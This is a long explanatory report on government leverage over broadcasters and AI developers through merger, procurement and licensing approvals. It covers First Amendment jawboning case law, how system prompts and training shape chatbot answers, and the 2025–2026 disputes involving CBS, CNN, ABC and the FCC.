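# Government leverage over AI model content through merger, procurement and licensing approvals

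## Three kinds of approval, how a model's answers are set, and the free-speech rules

Approval leverage is the influence an official gains over a company's conduct because the company needs a discretionary decision from government. A broadcaster needs regulators' consent to merge. A software firm that sells to government needs an agency to sign the contract, and in some countries a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) needs permission to offer a chatbot to the public. The official making the decision may care about something else, such as what the company broadcasts or what its chatbot tells people about a president. Sometimes the company changes its output without being asked, to avoid trouble or win favour. This is known as anticipatory compliance.

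The practice is much older than AI. In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), the law professor Genevieve Lakier recalls that critics accused President John F. Kennedy of threatening steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to make them hold down prices. Such informal pressure is called jawboning, a word that now mostly refers to officials pressing private companies to change or suppress speech. In 2025 and 2026, the main American disputes involved television networks and the developers of language models, the systems that generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

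### Mergers, contracts and permission to release

Two federal agencies, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission, review large mergers in the United States. The companies notify both and then wait, normally for 30 days, though a demand for more documents can extend the wait to many months. An agency that wants to stop a deal has to persuade a judge that it may substantially lessen competition. Antitrust officials therefore have wide discretion over which deals to investigate and which settlement terms to accept, but less over whether a deal is blocked. Many investigations end in a consent order, a binding settlement in which the company accepts terms without a trial.

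A deal that includes television or radio stations also needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), where the burden of proof is reversed. The companies must persuade the commission that transferring the broadcast licences serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", which is a broad standard. If they fail, the commission can send the deal to a hearing, and few deals go through after that. The commission aims to decide within 180 days but can pause the count.

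Procurement gives officials a different kind of freedom, because the agency decides what it wants to buy. It writes the requirements and picks the offer with the best value, usually after a competition. Losing bidders can protest that the agency broke its own rules, but they can't change what it wants to buy. Federal contracts also normally let the government end the deal "for convenience", even if the supplier hasn't breached it, so a company can lose work it has already won.

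A licence is permission to do what the law otherwise forbids. American broadcasters hold theirs for eight years at a time and renew them under a public-interest standard. For AI models the nearest equivalent is release approval, meaning permission, formal or informal, that a developer needs or awaits before offering a model. China runs a formal registration system for public chatbots. The United States has no general licensing statute for models, so any permission there rests on other legal powers or on the developer's wish to stay on good terms with officials, and a developer may struggle to find the standard written down anywhere. (Where a licensing scheme covers speech, US courts also insist on procedural limits such as a prompt decision.)

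An official can hurt a company just by delaying a decision. If a buyer has borrowed $5 billion at 8 per cent to acquire a rival, it pays about $33 million a month in interest while it waits to close the deal. Merger agreements also set an end date, after which either side can withdraw, sometimes with a large fee due, and employees and customers start to leave well before then. A developer waiting to release a model has a similar problem, since its competitors keep releasing theirs. Delay is also hard to challenge, because the agency can always reply that it is still studying the file.

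### Where a developer can change an answer

A language model first learns to predict which words come next in a very large body of text. The developer's choice of that text, called the training data, determines what information the model can draw on and, more loosely, which views appear in its answers by default. Changing the data is slow and expensive because the developer has to train the model again, and nobody can predict with much precision how the change will affect a particular answer.

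In post-training, the next stage, people or other models grade sample answers, and further training makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. Much of a chatbot's manner, values and refusals (declining to answer a question or do a task) comes from this stage. Developers describe the behavior they want in a model specification, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls a constitution. The specification takes effect mainly through training, as a guide for writing examples and grading answers, so editing it does little until the developer trains on the new version.

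The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message, is far quicker to change. An employee can rewrite it in minutes, and the next user gets different answers from the same model. Finally, output filters are separate programs that check a draft answer and can block or replace it.

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT put Donald Trump last when asked to rank recent US presidents on antisemitism, according to *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE. A model's answer to such a request depends partly on its system prompt. If the prompt told the model simply to answer questions directly, it would give a ranking, with reasons. If an added line told it not to rank political figures but to describe the evidence, it would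 probably describe each president's record without ranking them. If the added line instead gave special weight to moving the US embassy to Jerusalem and to the Abraham Accords, both of which Bailey cited in Trump's favour, the model might well rank Trump near the top.

Nobody has retrained the model in this example, and a user who sees only the answer cannot tell which line produced it, or whether the change came from the system prompt. Business customers who connect to the model directly, with their own system prompts, might notice no difference. The difference between the two added lines also matters legally, because a ban on rankings treats every president alike, while an official who demanded the embassy line would be imposing a viewpoint condition, which is one that applies depending on the opinion expressed.

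A usage policy is the developer's contractual rulebook for customers, and it can forbid a use that the model would assist. For instance, a policy might bar customers from tracking individuals without consent, while the model still summarises location records for anyone who asks because it can't tell from the records why the customer wants them. A government that persuades a developer to relax its policy changes what customers may do, but not necessarily how the model answers. The model can continue to refuse a task after the contract permits it.

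### Informal pressure

The US First Amendment restrains government and leaves private companies free to decide what they publish. A law that ordered chatbots to praise the president would directly conflict with it if a chatbot's output counts as speech. Jawboning, in which officials informally pressure a company, is harder to assess because the official issues no order and the company formally makes its own choice.

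The Supreme Court first dealt with this at length in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for young people, and police officers followed up with visits. The commission could not prosecute anyone, and Rhode Island's supreme court had concluded that distributors were free to ignore the notices. But the US Supreme Court looked at the practical effect, which was that a frightened distributor stopped selling the books. It held that the commission had created an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. The Court did not decide whether any of the listed books were legally obscene, and it left officials free to give genuine advice on how to comply with the law.

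Lakier shows that lower courts drew two different rules from that case over the next six decades. Some courts considered the official's purpose and how the target would understand the message. In 1976 a federal district court in California applied this approach to an FCC chairman, Richard Wiley, who had pressed the television networks to keep sex and violence out of early-evening programmes. Wiley had raised the prospect of hearings and of rules tying licence renewals to programming. The court found a violation even though network executives testified that the decision had been their own. An appeals court then vacated the ruling and sent the constitutional question to the FCC, which cleared its former chairman.

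Other courts required a threat to carry a certain amount of force before they would find coercion. Their leading case, *R.C. Maxwell v. New Hope* (1984), closely resembles approval leverage. A Pennsylvania borough wrote to a bank asking it to remove billboards from 150 acres it hoped to develop, and linked their removal to a favourable climate for the bank's plans. The bank complied, and its manager testified to wanting to stay in the council's "good graces". The appeals court saw no coercion, because the borough could threaten nothing worse than proceedings under a zoning ordinance it had not yet drafted. A court in Washington used the same reasoning to dismiss a claim that members of Congress had forced National Public Radio to drop a commentator by threatening its funding, since NPR could have refused.

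In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the complaint by the National Rifle Association (NRA) described a First Amendment violation by Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator. According to the complaint, whose allegations the justices had to assume were true, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's of London that her agency would be less interested in unrelated insurance violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. Vullo also sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties to the NRA. To bring such a claim, a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts weigh the official's authority, what the official said and how the recipient reacted.

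Under the decision, an offer to overlook violations in exchange for compliance can be as coercive as an explicit threat. The NRA's insurance programmes had broken New York law, but that did not excuse Vullo, because a regulator may not use enforcement of even a valid law against someone's advocacy. By the same logic, a merger's real competition problems would not excuse an official who offered to overlook them in return for friendlier news coverage.

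Lakier reads *Vullo* as settling the old disagreement in favour of the purpose-based approach. On this reading, officials may never use threats or promises to get private parties to suppress speech that the officials could not suppress themselves, regardless of how large the threat is or whether it works. Such a rule could make regulators stop talking to the companies they regulate, and Vullo's lawyers predicted havoc at every level of government. Lakier replies that criticism becomes regulation only when an official lays down a rule and attaches a penalty or a lost benefit to breaking it, so a governor can insult the NRA as long as no sanction follows.

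This account of where the Court's reasoning leads is persuasive, but lower courts have room to resist it. As Lakier concedes, the justices did not expressly reject the narrower decisions. Vullo also had direct power over the companies concerned, so the case offers little guidance on officials with weaker leverage. The test is also partly objective, so bad intent that nobody could detect in the official's words or conduct would not be enough. The two readings differ less than they seem to for merger and licensing decisions, because the official controls the approval the company needs. The difficulty there will more often be that the official's remarks are vague, such as a comment about "bias" made while the company's application is pending.

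Eugene Volokh (2025), a First Amendment scholar who was one of the NRA's lawyers in *Vullo*, put this problem before a Senate committee. Volokh thinks officials should often be able to make requests about speech. A national security official who tells an editor that a story will get intelligence sources killed is giving the editor useful information, and appeals courts have generally allowed requests that carry no threat. But the line between persuasion and coercion is unclear, so Volokh draws on labour law. When courts judge what an employer tells workers about unions, they consider that workers depend on their jobs and are therefore quick to pick up hints. Companies that depend on a regulator are similarly alert to hints, so the regulator would have to take more care to show that refusing a request carries no penalty. Where there is serious concern about coercion, Volokh doubts that a standard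 disclaimer at the foot of an email would be enough.

Almost all these cases concern pressure to remove speech. Pressure on an AI developer may also aim to add it, such as a kinder assessment of a politician. Lakier found no court that had decided whether the jawboning rule covers this, but argues that it should, because the First Amendment also protects a right not to speak. That argument looks sound, and the distinction between removing and adding speech is hard to draw for a chatbot anyway, since changing a ranking replaces one answer with another.

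Plaintiffs must also get a court to hear their complaint. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users sued over federal pressure on platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. An appeals court had gone further than *Vullo* by treating some official advice as unlawful even without coercion. The Supreme Court threw the case out, 6–3, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal stake needed to sue. They had to show that government pressure caused the removal of their own posts and was likely to continue. A chatbot user who suspects that officials got an answer changed would have to meet the same standard of proof with even less evidence.

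On Lakier's reading, a company that officials pressure directly does not have to clear that hurdle, because the interference with its own editorial judgement is the injury. Such companies hardly ever sue, though, because regulators can approve or delay a merger, open an investigation or order an audit, and a lawsuit over one programme or one chatbot answer is rarely worth that risk. In *Vullo*, for example, the NRA brought the case without the insurers.

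The NRA also gained little from its victory. On remand the appeals court gave Vullo qualified immunity, which shields officials from personal liability unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The NRA (2025) petitioned the Supreme Court again, quoting the appeals court's view that a reasonable officer would probably have thought the conduct permissible. The justices let that ruling stand in February 2026, Foretek (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Won't Review NRA's Qualified Immunity Case*. Plaintiffs who sue federal officials are even worse off, because Congress has never authorised damages against those officials for First Amendment violations. Lakier notes that this leaves only an injunction, which does little about pressure that has already succeeded.

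### Conditions, contractors and retaliation

Government can also write its demand into the terms of a deal. An unconstitutional condition is a benefit offered on terms that require giving up a constitutional right, and two Supreme Court decisions on funding illustrate the limits. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. It reasoned that Congress could decide what its programme was for, and that clinics could still discuss abortion outside the funded project. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. It did so because the requirement governed what the groups professed everywhere, including in work they paid for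 themselves.

Applied to AI, the distinction suggests that an agency may specify how a chatbot it buys for its own staff should behave, but may not use the contract to control the model's output for everyone else. Both cases concerned grants, and a government may well have more freedom when buying a tool for its own use than when giving out subsidies. However, the same trained model often serves both the agency and the public. A developer can meet the agency's requirements with a system prompt that only the agency's users receive. If it changes the model's post-training instead, the change also reaches the public, even if the contract covers only the agency's use.

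Government contractors have some protection for what they say outside their contract work. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish haulier in Kansas lost a county contract after criticising the county's governing board. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* (1996), a city dropped a towing firm from its call list after the owner refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and backed his opponent. The Supreme Court let both claims proceed. In *Umbehr*, it told lower courts to balance the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services, but said it was not deciding whether bidders with no existing government relationship are protected. A developer seeking its first government contract therefore has a weaker claim than one that already has a contract.

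Both cases are instances of retaliation. A retaliation claim has three elements: the plaintiff engaged in protected speech, the government did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and the speech caused the government's action. Causation is usually the disputed element, because officials can defeat the claim by showing that they would have made the same decision anyway, and in procurement there are many respectable reasons to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has ruled on a retaliation claim in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses of its models.

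### Whether a model's output is speech

All of this assumes that the First Amendment protects the speech at issue, and no appellate court has decided whether it protects a language model's output. The leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, followed the suicide of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had used the company's companion chatbot. In May 2025 the trial judge let most of the claims proceed. The company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains, but the judge declined at that stage to hold that the output was protected. The title of that law-firm note therefore somewhat overstates the ruling. The case settled in January 2026 before any higher court could take up the question, according to *The Listener’s First Amendment*, a student law-review article. The same article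 contrasts the case with *Walters*, a defamation suit against OpenAI in which the court applied ordinary libel rules much as if ChatGPT's output were a publisher's words.

The case for First Amendment protection of AI output rests mainly on the rights of developers and users. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) compares developers with social media companies, whose selection of posts the Supreme Court treated as expressive in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barthold argues that developers make editorial decisions when they choose training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails, and that the public has a separate right to receive the output. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), a digital-rights group, makes a similar argument and warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

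*Moody* is an uncertain basis for protecting a model's answers. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it hands the decision to an AI tool. That doubt is weaker for the system prompt and model specification, which people write and which state fairly plainly what the company wants its product to say. It is stronger for individual answers, since ChatGPT can rank presidents on antisemitism even if no one at OpenAI has ever formed a view on how they compare. Even so, a developer resisting an official's demand to change its model is probably in a better position than this doubt suggests, because the demand targets choices that people make.

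Courts may not settle this question soon. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, expects it to return and thinks many chatbot outputs deserve protection. The case most likely to raise it at present is a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, in which the plaintiff says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Columbia Journalism Review described the case as still in its early stages. Like *Garcia*, it concerns whether a company must pay for physical harm, and a judge could let the claim proceed on narrow grounds without deciding what happens when an official simply dislikes a political answer.

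## CBS, ABC and the broadcast regulator, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026 the owners of two American television networks, CBS and ABC, changed what they broadcast or who ran their newsrooms while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had the power to harm their businesses. Most of the changes at CBS have lasted. ABC took a comedian off the air for six days, then put him back. A little over a year later, it won a court order against the FCC.

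The FCC licenses individual stations, not networks, and section 326 of the Communications Act forbids it to censor them. The commission has nevertheless long claimed a narrow power over "news distortion". It acts only on evidence from outside the broadcast, such as an insider's testimony or a written instruction, that a station deliberately falsified news about a significant event. Choosing which part of an interview to air does not normally meet that test, and the commission has very rarely found a violation. A complaint can still worry a broadcaster because it may stay open for years, and the commissioners who control it also vote on the owner's licences and mergers.

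### The Paramount–Skydance approval

CBS belonged to Paramount Global, which agreed in July 2024 to an $8 billion merger with Skydance Media, David Ellison's film company. The FCC accepted the applications for review on 6 September 2024. A month later the CBS news programme "60 Minutes" interviewed Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president. "60 Minutes" aired one part of her answer to a question about Israel, and "Face the Nation", another CBS programme, aired a different part. The Center for American Rights, a conservative legal group, filed a news-distortion complaint on 16 October. Trump sued CBS two weeks later, accusing it of editing the interview to help Harris. He first demanded $10 billion and later raised this to $20 billion.

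The same group asked the FCC to approve the merger only if the companies made commitments about ideological bias at CBS. Paramount and Skydance objected in January 2025, according to the FCC order that eventually approved the deal, *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025). They argued that any viewpoint-related condition would override CBS's editorial discretion and "amount to an attack on the First Amendment". The group replied by proposing four steps that it thought the Constitution allowed, including an ombudsman (an official who hears complaints) with "real power" and reliable funding.

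That month the FCC's outgoing Democratic chair dismissed the distortion complaint. The commission revived it within a week under Brendan Carr, Trump's choice as chairman. CBS then handed over the full transcript and video, which showed that both excerpts came from one longer answer.

Grantham-Philips and Liedtke (2025), in *From ‘diversity of viewpoints’ to ‘cowardly capitulation,’ the Paramount/Skydance merger clears*, reported that Paramount had begun overseeing stories on CBS's "60 Minutes" in new ways. The programme's executive producer, Bill Owens, resigned in April 2025, saying he was no longer free to run the show as he had before. Wendy McMahon, the head of CBS News, left in May over disagreements about the company's direction. If executives were tightening control to protect the merger, this was anticipatory compliance, but the resignations don't show that any particular story changed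 as a result.

In early July Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit, which CBS had argued was baseless. The money went towards Trump's future presidential library and legal fees. Paramount did not apologise, though it agreed to release transcripts of future "60 Minutes" interviews with presidential candidates. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the payment "could be bribery in plain sight". Later that month, days after Stephen Colbert had attacked the settlement on air, CBS announced it would end his "Late Show". The company called the cancellation a financial decision. This is plausible, since late-night television has been losing advertising for years, but the timing made many people inside and outside the company doubt it.

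On 22 July Skydance's general counsel sent Carr two letters setting out commitments. Two days later the FCC approved the deal by 2–1, with the Republicans Carr and Olivia Trusty in favour and the Democrat Anna Gomez against. The review had lasted 321 days, beyond the commission's 180-day target. The companies caused part of the delay by amending their applications, which led to a second round of public comment.

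Skydance promised that, for at least two years, an ombudsman would report to the new company's president and evaluate "any complaints of bias or other concerns involving CBS". It also promised to include a range of political and ideological viewpoints in the company's news and entertainment, and to keep CBS's reporting "fair, unbiased, and fact-based". It confirmed that Paramount's diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes had ended and promised not to create new ones. This promise extended to hiring, training, sponsorships, the choice of suppliers and the company's public messaging.

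The legal status of Skydance's promises to the FCC is unclear. In a footnote, the FCC described its approval as "not conditional", which let it dismiss a request for conditions from CBS's affiliated stations. Yet it accepted Skydance's commitments as "firm and definite" and made its conclusion "subject to the commitments contained herein". It also kept the distortion case open, while noting that CBS and Skydance had now done both things the complainant asked for by releasing the transcript and committing to viewpoint diversity. A company in that position would be unwise to treat its promises as optional, so in practice they were merger conditions. Merger conditions here are promises or terms attached to government consent, whether the agency orders them or the company offers them.

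Carr's public defence, in a press release (FCC, 2025), was that Americans no longer trust the national news media to report fairly, and that Skydance's promises, if kept, would help CBS operate in the public interest and begin to earn back that trust. Broadcasters do have public-interest duties that newspapers lack, because they use scarce airwaves under licence. The commission could also point out that it had ordered nothing and had only given credit for what the company volunteered. As a precedent, it had approved a similar ombudsman at NBC when Comcast bought NBC Universal in 2011. But that ombudsman was meant to protect NBC's journalists from interference by their new corporate owner, whereas Skydance's hears complaints that the journalists are biased.

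In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) accused the FCC of using its power to push Paramount into settling a private lawsuit, and of now imposing "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions and editorial judgment". No public document proves the first accusation. The FCC treated the suit as unrelated to the merger, and Carr's statement did not mention it, as TV Technology's *FCC Approves $8 Billion Skydance-Paramount Merger* noted. Gomez's case for the first accusation rests on the order of events and the weakness of the suit.

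The second accusation has much better support, most of it in the approval order. The commission rejected labour unions' request for a minimum amount of programming made by their members, saying the First Amendment and section 326 prevented it from imposing one. It told other objectors, who complained about practices common across the industry, to wait for a general rulemaking. But Carr's complaint about the "legacy national news media" was just as general. The commission also counts a benefit only if it comes from the deal, can be verified and is likely to reach consumers, and it is hard to see how anyone would verify that a network's reporting is unbiased.

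Skydance volunteered the promises, but that doesn't settle much either. In January the companies had called such terms an attack on the First Amendment, and by July Skydance was offering something close to them. Nothing suggests that its lawyers had changed their view of the law in between. Under *Vullo*, inducements can be as coercive as threats, so the voluntary form of the letters alone would not have protected the FCC if Skydance had sued. But Skydance had no reason to sue, because it wanted the deal and may well have wanted the changes too.

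### CBS News under its new owner

The deal closed on 7 August 2025. In September the company appointed Kenneth Weinstein as ombudsman. Weinstein had run the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and Trump had nominated him as ambassador to Japan in 2020. The appointment fulfilled the written commitment, but the role is weaker than the one the Center for American Rights had proposed, because the ombudsman reports to management and the commitment does not require findings to be published.

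That month "Face the Nation" also stopped editing its interviews. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had complained that the programme cut part of an interview, and CBS announced that it would show interviews live or as recorded, with exceptions for legal and national security reasons. The network attributed the new policy to audience feedback. This is one of the clearest documented changes at CBS, because the rule followed within days of an official's objection to a particular edit. The rule is defensible, since viewers see everything the guest said, but it makes it harder for journalists to remove false statements.

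In October Paramount bought *The Free Press*, an opinion and news site, and made its founder, Bari Weiss, editor-in-chief of CBS News. Weiss had often criticised mainstream newsrooms for left-wing conformity. The appointment fits Skydance's promise of wider viewpoints, but the company's letters to the FCC did not call for it. Ellison had an owner's ordinary right to choose an editor and could have appointed her without any pressure from Washington.

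In the best-known dispute over a particular story, Weiss withdrew a "60 Minutes" report on 21 December 2025, hours before its scheduled broadcast. The report was about Venezuelan men whom the administration had sent to a prison in El Salvador. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, told colleagues in a memo that CBS's lawyers and standards staff had cleared it and that the decision was political. Weiss replied that it wasn't ready and needed a stronger effort to get administration officials on camera. Alfonsi's sharpest objection was that if a report can't run without the government's participation, officials can stop it by declining to comment. CBS broadcast the report on 18 January 2026 with additional material about the government's position. The motive for the delay and the additions is disputed. Editors do hold stories for more reporting, though seldom after the network has advertised them.

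Another case involved the equal-time rule, which requires a station that gives airtime to one candidate to offer comparable time to opponents. News interviews are exempt, and talk shows had long assumed that the exemption covered them, but in January 2026 the FCC warned them not to rely on that assumption. In February Colbert, whose show had three months left, told viewers that CBS lawyers had stopped the show from broadcasting an interview with James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. CBS denied forbidding the interview and said it had given legal guidance about the rule and suggested ways to comply. Colbert put the interview on YouTube, where the rule doesn't apply. In both accounts, the interview was dropped from the broadcast after lawyers raised a risk that the FCC had created the month before.

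Staff turnover at CBS News has been heavy. *Former '60 Minutes' correspondent speculates Bari Weiss' days are numbered* (2026), from the partisan left-leaning site Raw Story, reported that seven of the ten *60 Minutes* correspondents were gone by June and that staff called 28 May "Black Thursday". More departures followed in November, according to *Why Bari Weiss’ CBS News Is Going Through More Staff Shakeups* (Swann, 2026). These numbers don't show how much of the turnover came from political pressure, a new editor's wish for a new team, or the cost-cutting that usually follows a merger.

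Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of CBS's coverage before and after the sale. A good study would sample the same kinds of story in both periods, hide the dates from the people coding them, and track other networks over the same months to separate changes at CBS from changes in the news. The closest thing in the merger record is a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, which rated 92 per cent of television coverage of Trump's new administration negative in early 2025. The Center for American Rights sent the count to the FCC as proof of bias, but a tally of tone can't prove bias, because accurate coverage of a policy that is going badly will also be negative.

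### Warner Bros. Discovery and CNN

Ellison's company, Paramount, then tried to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN. Trump had attacked CNN for years, and in December 2025, days after Paramount launched a hostile bid, he accused the network of spreading "poison and lies" and called its sale imperative. During the war with Iran in 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly wished for Ellison to take control of CNN as soon as possible. Officials were expressing a preference about who should own a news channel while the Justice Department was reviewing the purchase. The department cleared it on 12 June 2026 without asking for concessions. Favouritism could explain that outcome, but so could an ordinary judgement that the merger would not harm competition.

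Twelve states, led by California, sued to block the deal and settled in September. *CNN now has a new owner* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes the settlement's terms on news. Within 180 days, the company must create a News Editorial Independence Board of five active or retired journalists, each with at least ten years' experience. The board will write guiding principles based on the two networks' existing standards, resolve disputes between their journalists and corporate management, and monitor "adherence to ethical journalism". The company's directors appoint the board's members and receive its reports, and Ellison remains chairman of the company. Megan Duncan, who teaches journalism at Virginia Tech, expects this to weaken the board.

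State officials also used their ability to hold up a merger to obtain terms about how newsrooms work. Their terms are easier to defend than Skydance's promises to Carr, because they are mainly meant to shield journalists from the owner and don't require any particular balance in coverage. But a body that monitors ethical journalism as part of a settlement with government could still do some harm. Colorado and Washington joined the wider settlement but declined to sign this part of it. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, objected for a different reason. He had wanted the company to sell CNN and CBS.

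The $81 billion takeover closed on 6 October 2026, and the combined company took the name Skydance. Any foreign regulator whose consent was legally required must have given it by then. Sovereign wealth funds from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates hold large indirect, non-voting stakes, which critics see as another possible route for influence.

Little has visibly changed at CNN so far. Mark Thompson, who has led the network since 2023, remains editor-in-chief, separate from Weiss, and told staff that his responsibilities would stay the same. Ellison has promised complete editorial independence and denies discussing news with politicians beyond telling them that the company wants to be in the "truth business". The White House barred CNN from the building in September over its coverage, along with Politico and the news channel MS NOW, and the three are suing. If Trump expected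 the new owner to soften CNN, the ban suggests that this had not happened by the eve of the takeover. J. Christopher Hamilton of Syracuse University thinks the real test will come when the network's independence becomes expensive for its parent company.

### The Kimmel suspension

Disney, which owns ABC, had no merger before the FCC in September 2025, but some of the companies that carry ABC's programmes did. A network owns only a few of its stations and reaches the rest of the country through affiliates, independently owned stations that contract to carry its shows but may sometimes replace them. Nexstar, one of the largest owners of ABC affiliates, had agreed in August to buy a rival, Tegna, for $6.2 billion. It needed the FCC's consent, as well as relief from a rule that stops one owner's stations from reaching more than 39 per cent of television households.

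On 15 September, five days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the ABC late-night host Jimmy Kimmel told viewers that Trump's supporters were trying to portray the suspect as anything but one of their own. Carr discussed this on a podcast on 17 September. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." He said the companies could find ways to act on Kimmel, or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead".

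Within hours, Nexstar announced that its ABC stations would drop Kimmel's show for the foreseeable future. ABC then suspended it indefinitely. Sinclair, another large station owner, also dropped the show and said Kimmel should apologise and donate to Kirk's family and organisation. Carr publicly thanked Nexstar. Nexstar said its executives had made the decision alone and had not communicated with the FCC beforehand, and Sinclair also denied any government influence. Disney later said it had wanted to avoid inflaming a tense situation and considered some of the remarks ill-timed.

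These denials are less informative than they seem, because the official had already stated his wishes on a podcast and Nexstar didn't need to call him to learn them. Nexstar also had a reason to comply, since it needed FCC approval for a $6 billion deal. But its stations serve many conservative areas, and some of its viewers were certainly angry. Nexstar and Sinclair together controlled about a quarter of ABC's affiliates. ABC may have acted because it feared the FCC, because it feared losing stations that feared the FCC, or because it thought the joke was a mistake.

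Hundreds of actors and other performers signed an open letter in protest, and many people cancelled Disney's streaming services. Monthly cancellations of Disney+ roughly doubled in September, according to the research firm Antenna, although Disney also announced a price rise that month. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who dislikes Kimmel, called Carr's remarks "dangerous as hell". Carr denied threatening anyone and blamed the suspension on Kimmel's ratings. ABC brought the show back on 23 September to an unusually large audience. Nexstar and Sinclair kept it off their stations for three more days, then restored it without the apology or donation that Sinclair had asked for.

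The FCC's Media Bureau approved Nexstar's purchase of Tegna in March 2026, after Trump had endorsed it, and waived the ownership cap. A group of states and the satellite broadcaster DirecTV challenged the deal in court on antitrust grounds. There is no evidence that dropping Kimmel earned Nexstar the approval, and a Republican commission that favoured looser ownership rules might well have granted it anyway.

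### The early review of ABC's licences

In April 2026, after returning to the air, Kimmel made another joke, this time about Trump and the first lady, and Trump demanded that ABC fire him. The next day the FCC's Media Bureau ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for licence renewal by 28 May. The two-page order cited possible "unlawful discrimination", according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). The commission later said that ABC had failed to supply documents for an investigation of its diversity practices.

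The stations' licences were due to expire between December 2028 and August 2031, so the FCC's demand for early renewal applications came two and a half to more than five years ahead of schedule. *Institute files joint comment to FCC on early license renewal order*, from the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, called it the first such demand to cover all of a network's own stations. According to ABC, until the day before the order the FCC had not called in any licence early for more than half a century. ABC also contends that the law doesn't allow the FCC to grant a renewal so far in advance. If so, the review could only remain open or go against the stations.

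In its lawsuit ABC describes one programming decision that the review affected. Trump gave a televised address on 16 July 2026, and ABC decided not to interrupt its schedule for it. The network says it put the speech on its streaming news channel, which it ordinarily would not have done, because it knew the president wanted live coverage and had weighed the risk of retaliation. During the address Trump called for ABC and NBC to lose their licences, and Carr later said the commission would consider ABC's choice in its review. ABC has an interest in showing that the pressure worked, so its account needs some caution. But the account is unusually specific, and companies rarely admit to changing their output out of fear.

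Disney and ABC sued in August. Carr replied that they had sued "at the wrong time in the wrong court" because the Communications Act sends challenges to appeals courts after the commission has made a final decision (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*). Justice Department lawyers added that the suit would stop the FCC from finding out whether the stations had met their legal duties. Both arguments have some force, since companies can't normally halt an investigation by calling it political. ABC replied that the threat of losing the licences was already causing harm, and that the commission had skipped less intrusive ways of getting documents. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued in *TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) that the FCC could bring an ordinary enforcement case if it had evidence of discrimination, and could propose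 rules that a court could review if it wanted new public-interest duties.

On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan, a Biden appointee in Washington, blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licences. "This is not a close case," AliKhan wrote (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). The judge found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation, including causation, which is usually difficult to show. AliKhan reasoned that losing a licence is an "existential" penalty, so even starting proceedings could deter a broadcaster of ordinary firmness (Inquisitr, 2026, *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses*). AliKhan also refused to dismiss the case. The FCC said the injunction was wrong on the facts and the law and that it expects to win in the end.

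AliKhan declined ABC's request to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" to coerce the network, because ABC had not specified what future threats it meant. The injunction therefore does not stop Carr from speaking on podcasts. It also does not cover a separate dispute over whether the equal-time rule applies to ABC's talk show "The View". Gomez welcomed the ruling as proof that the FCC is a "paper tiger". That seems too optimistic, given that ABC spent seven months under review and rearranged its coverage of a presidential speech during that time.

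### Why CBS's changes lasted and ABC's did not

Disney and Paramount both made payments and behaved similarly at first, but they differed in what they needed next. In December 2024 Disney's network ABC agreed to give $15 million towards Trump's presidential library to settle a defamation suit over remarks by one of its anchors. Nine months later ABC suspended Kimmel within hours of Carr's podcast appearance.

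Paramount needed the FCC's approval and carried the burden of proof. Its buyer's money depended on the decision, and every month of delay hurt. ABC already had its licences, and the commission could have revoked them only through a hearing and court appeals that could last years, as Gomez pointed out when the review began. Delay therefore favoured ABC, at least by comparison. Nexstar, like Paramount, needed consent to a merger, and it was the first to drop the show.

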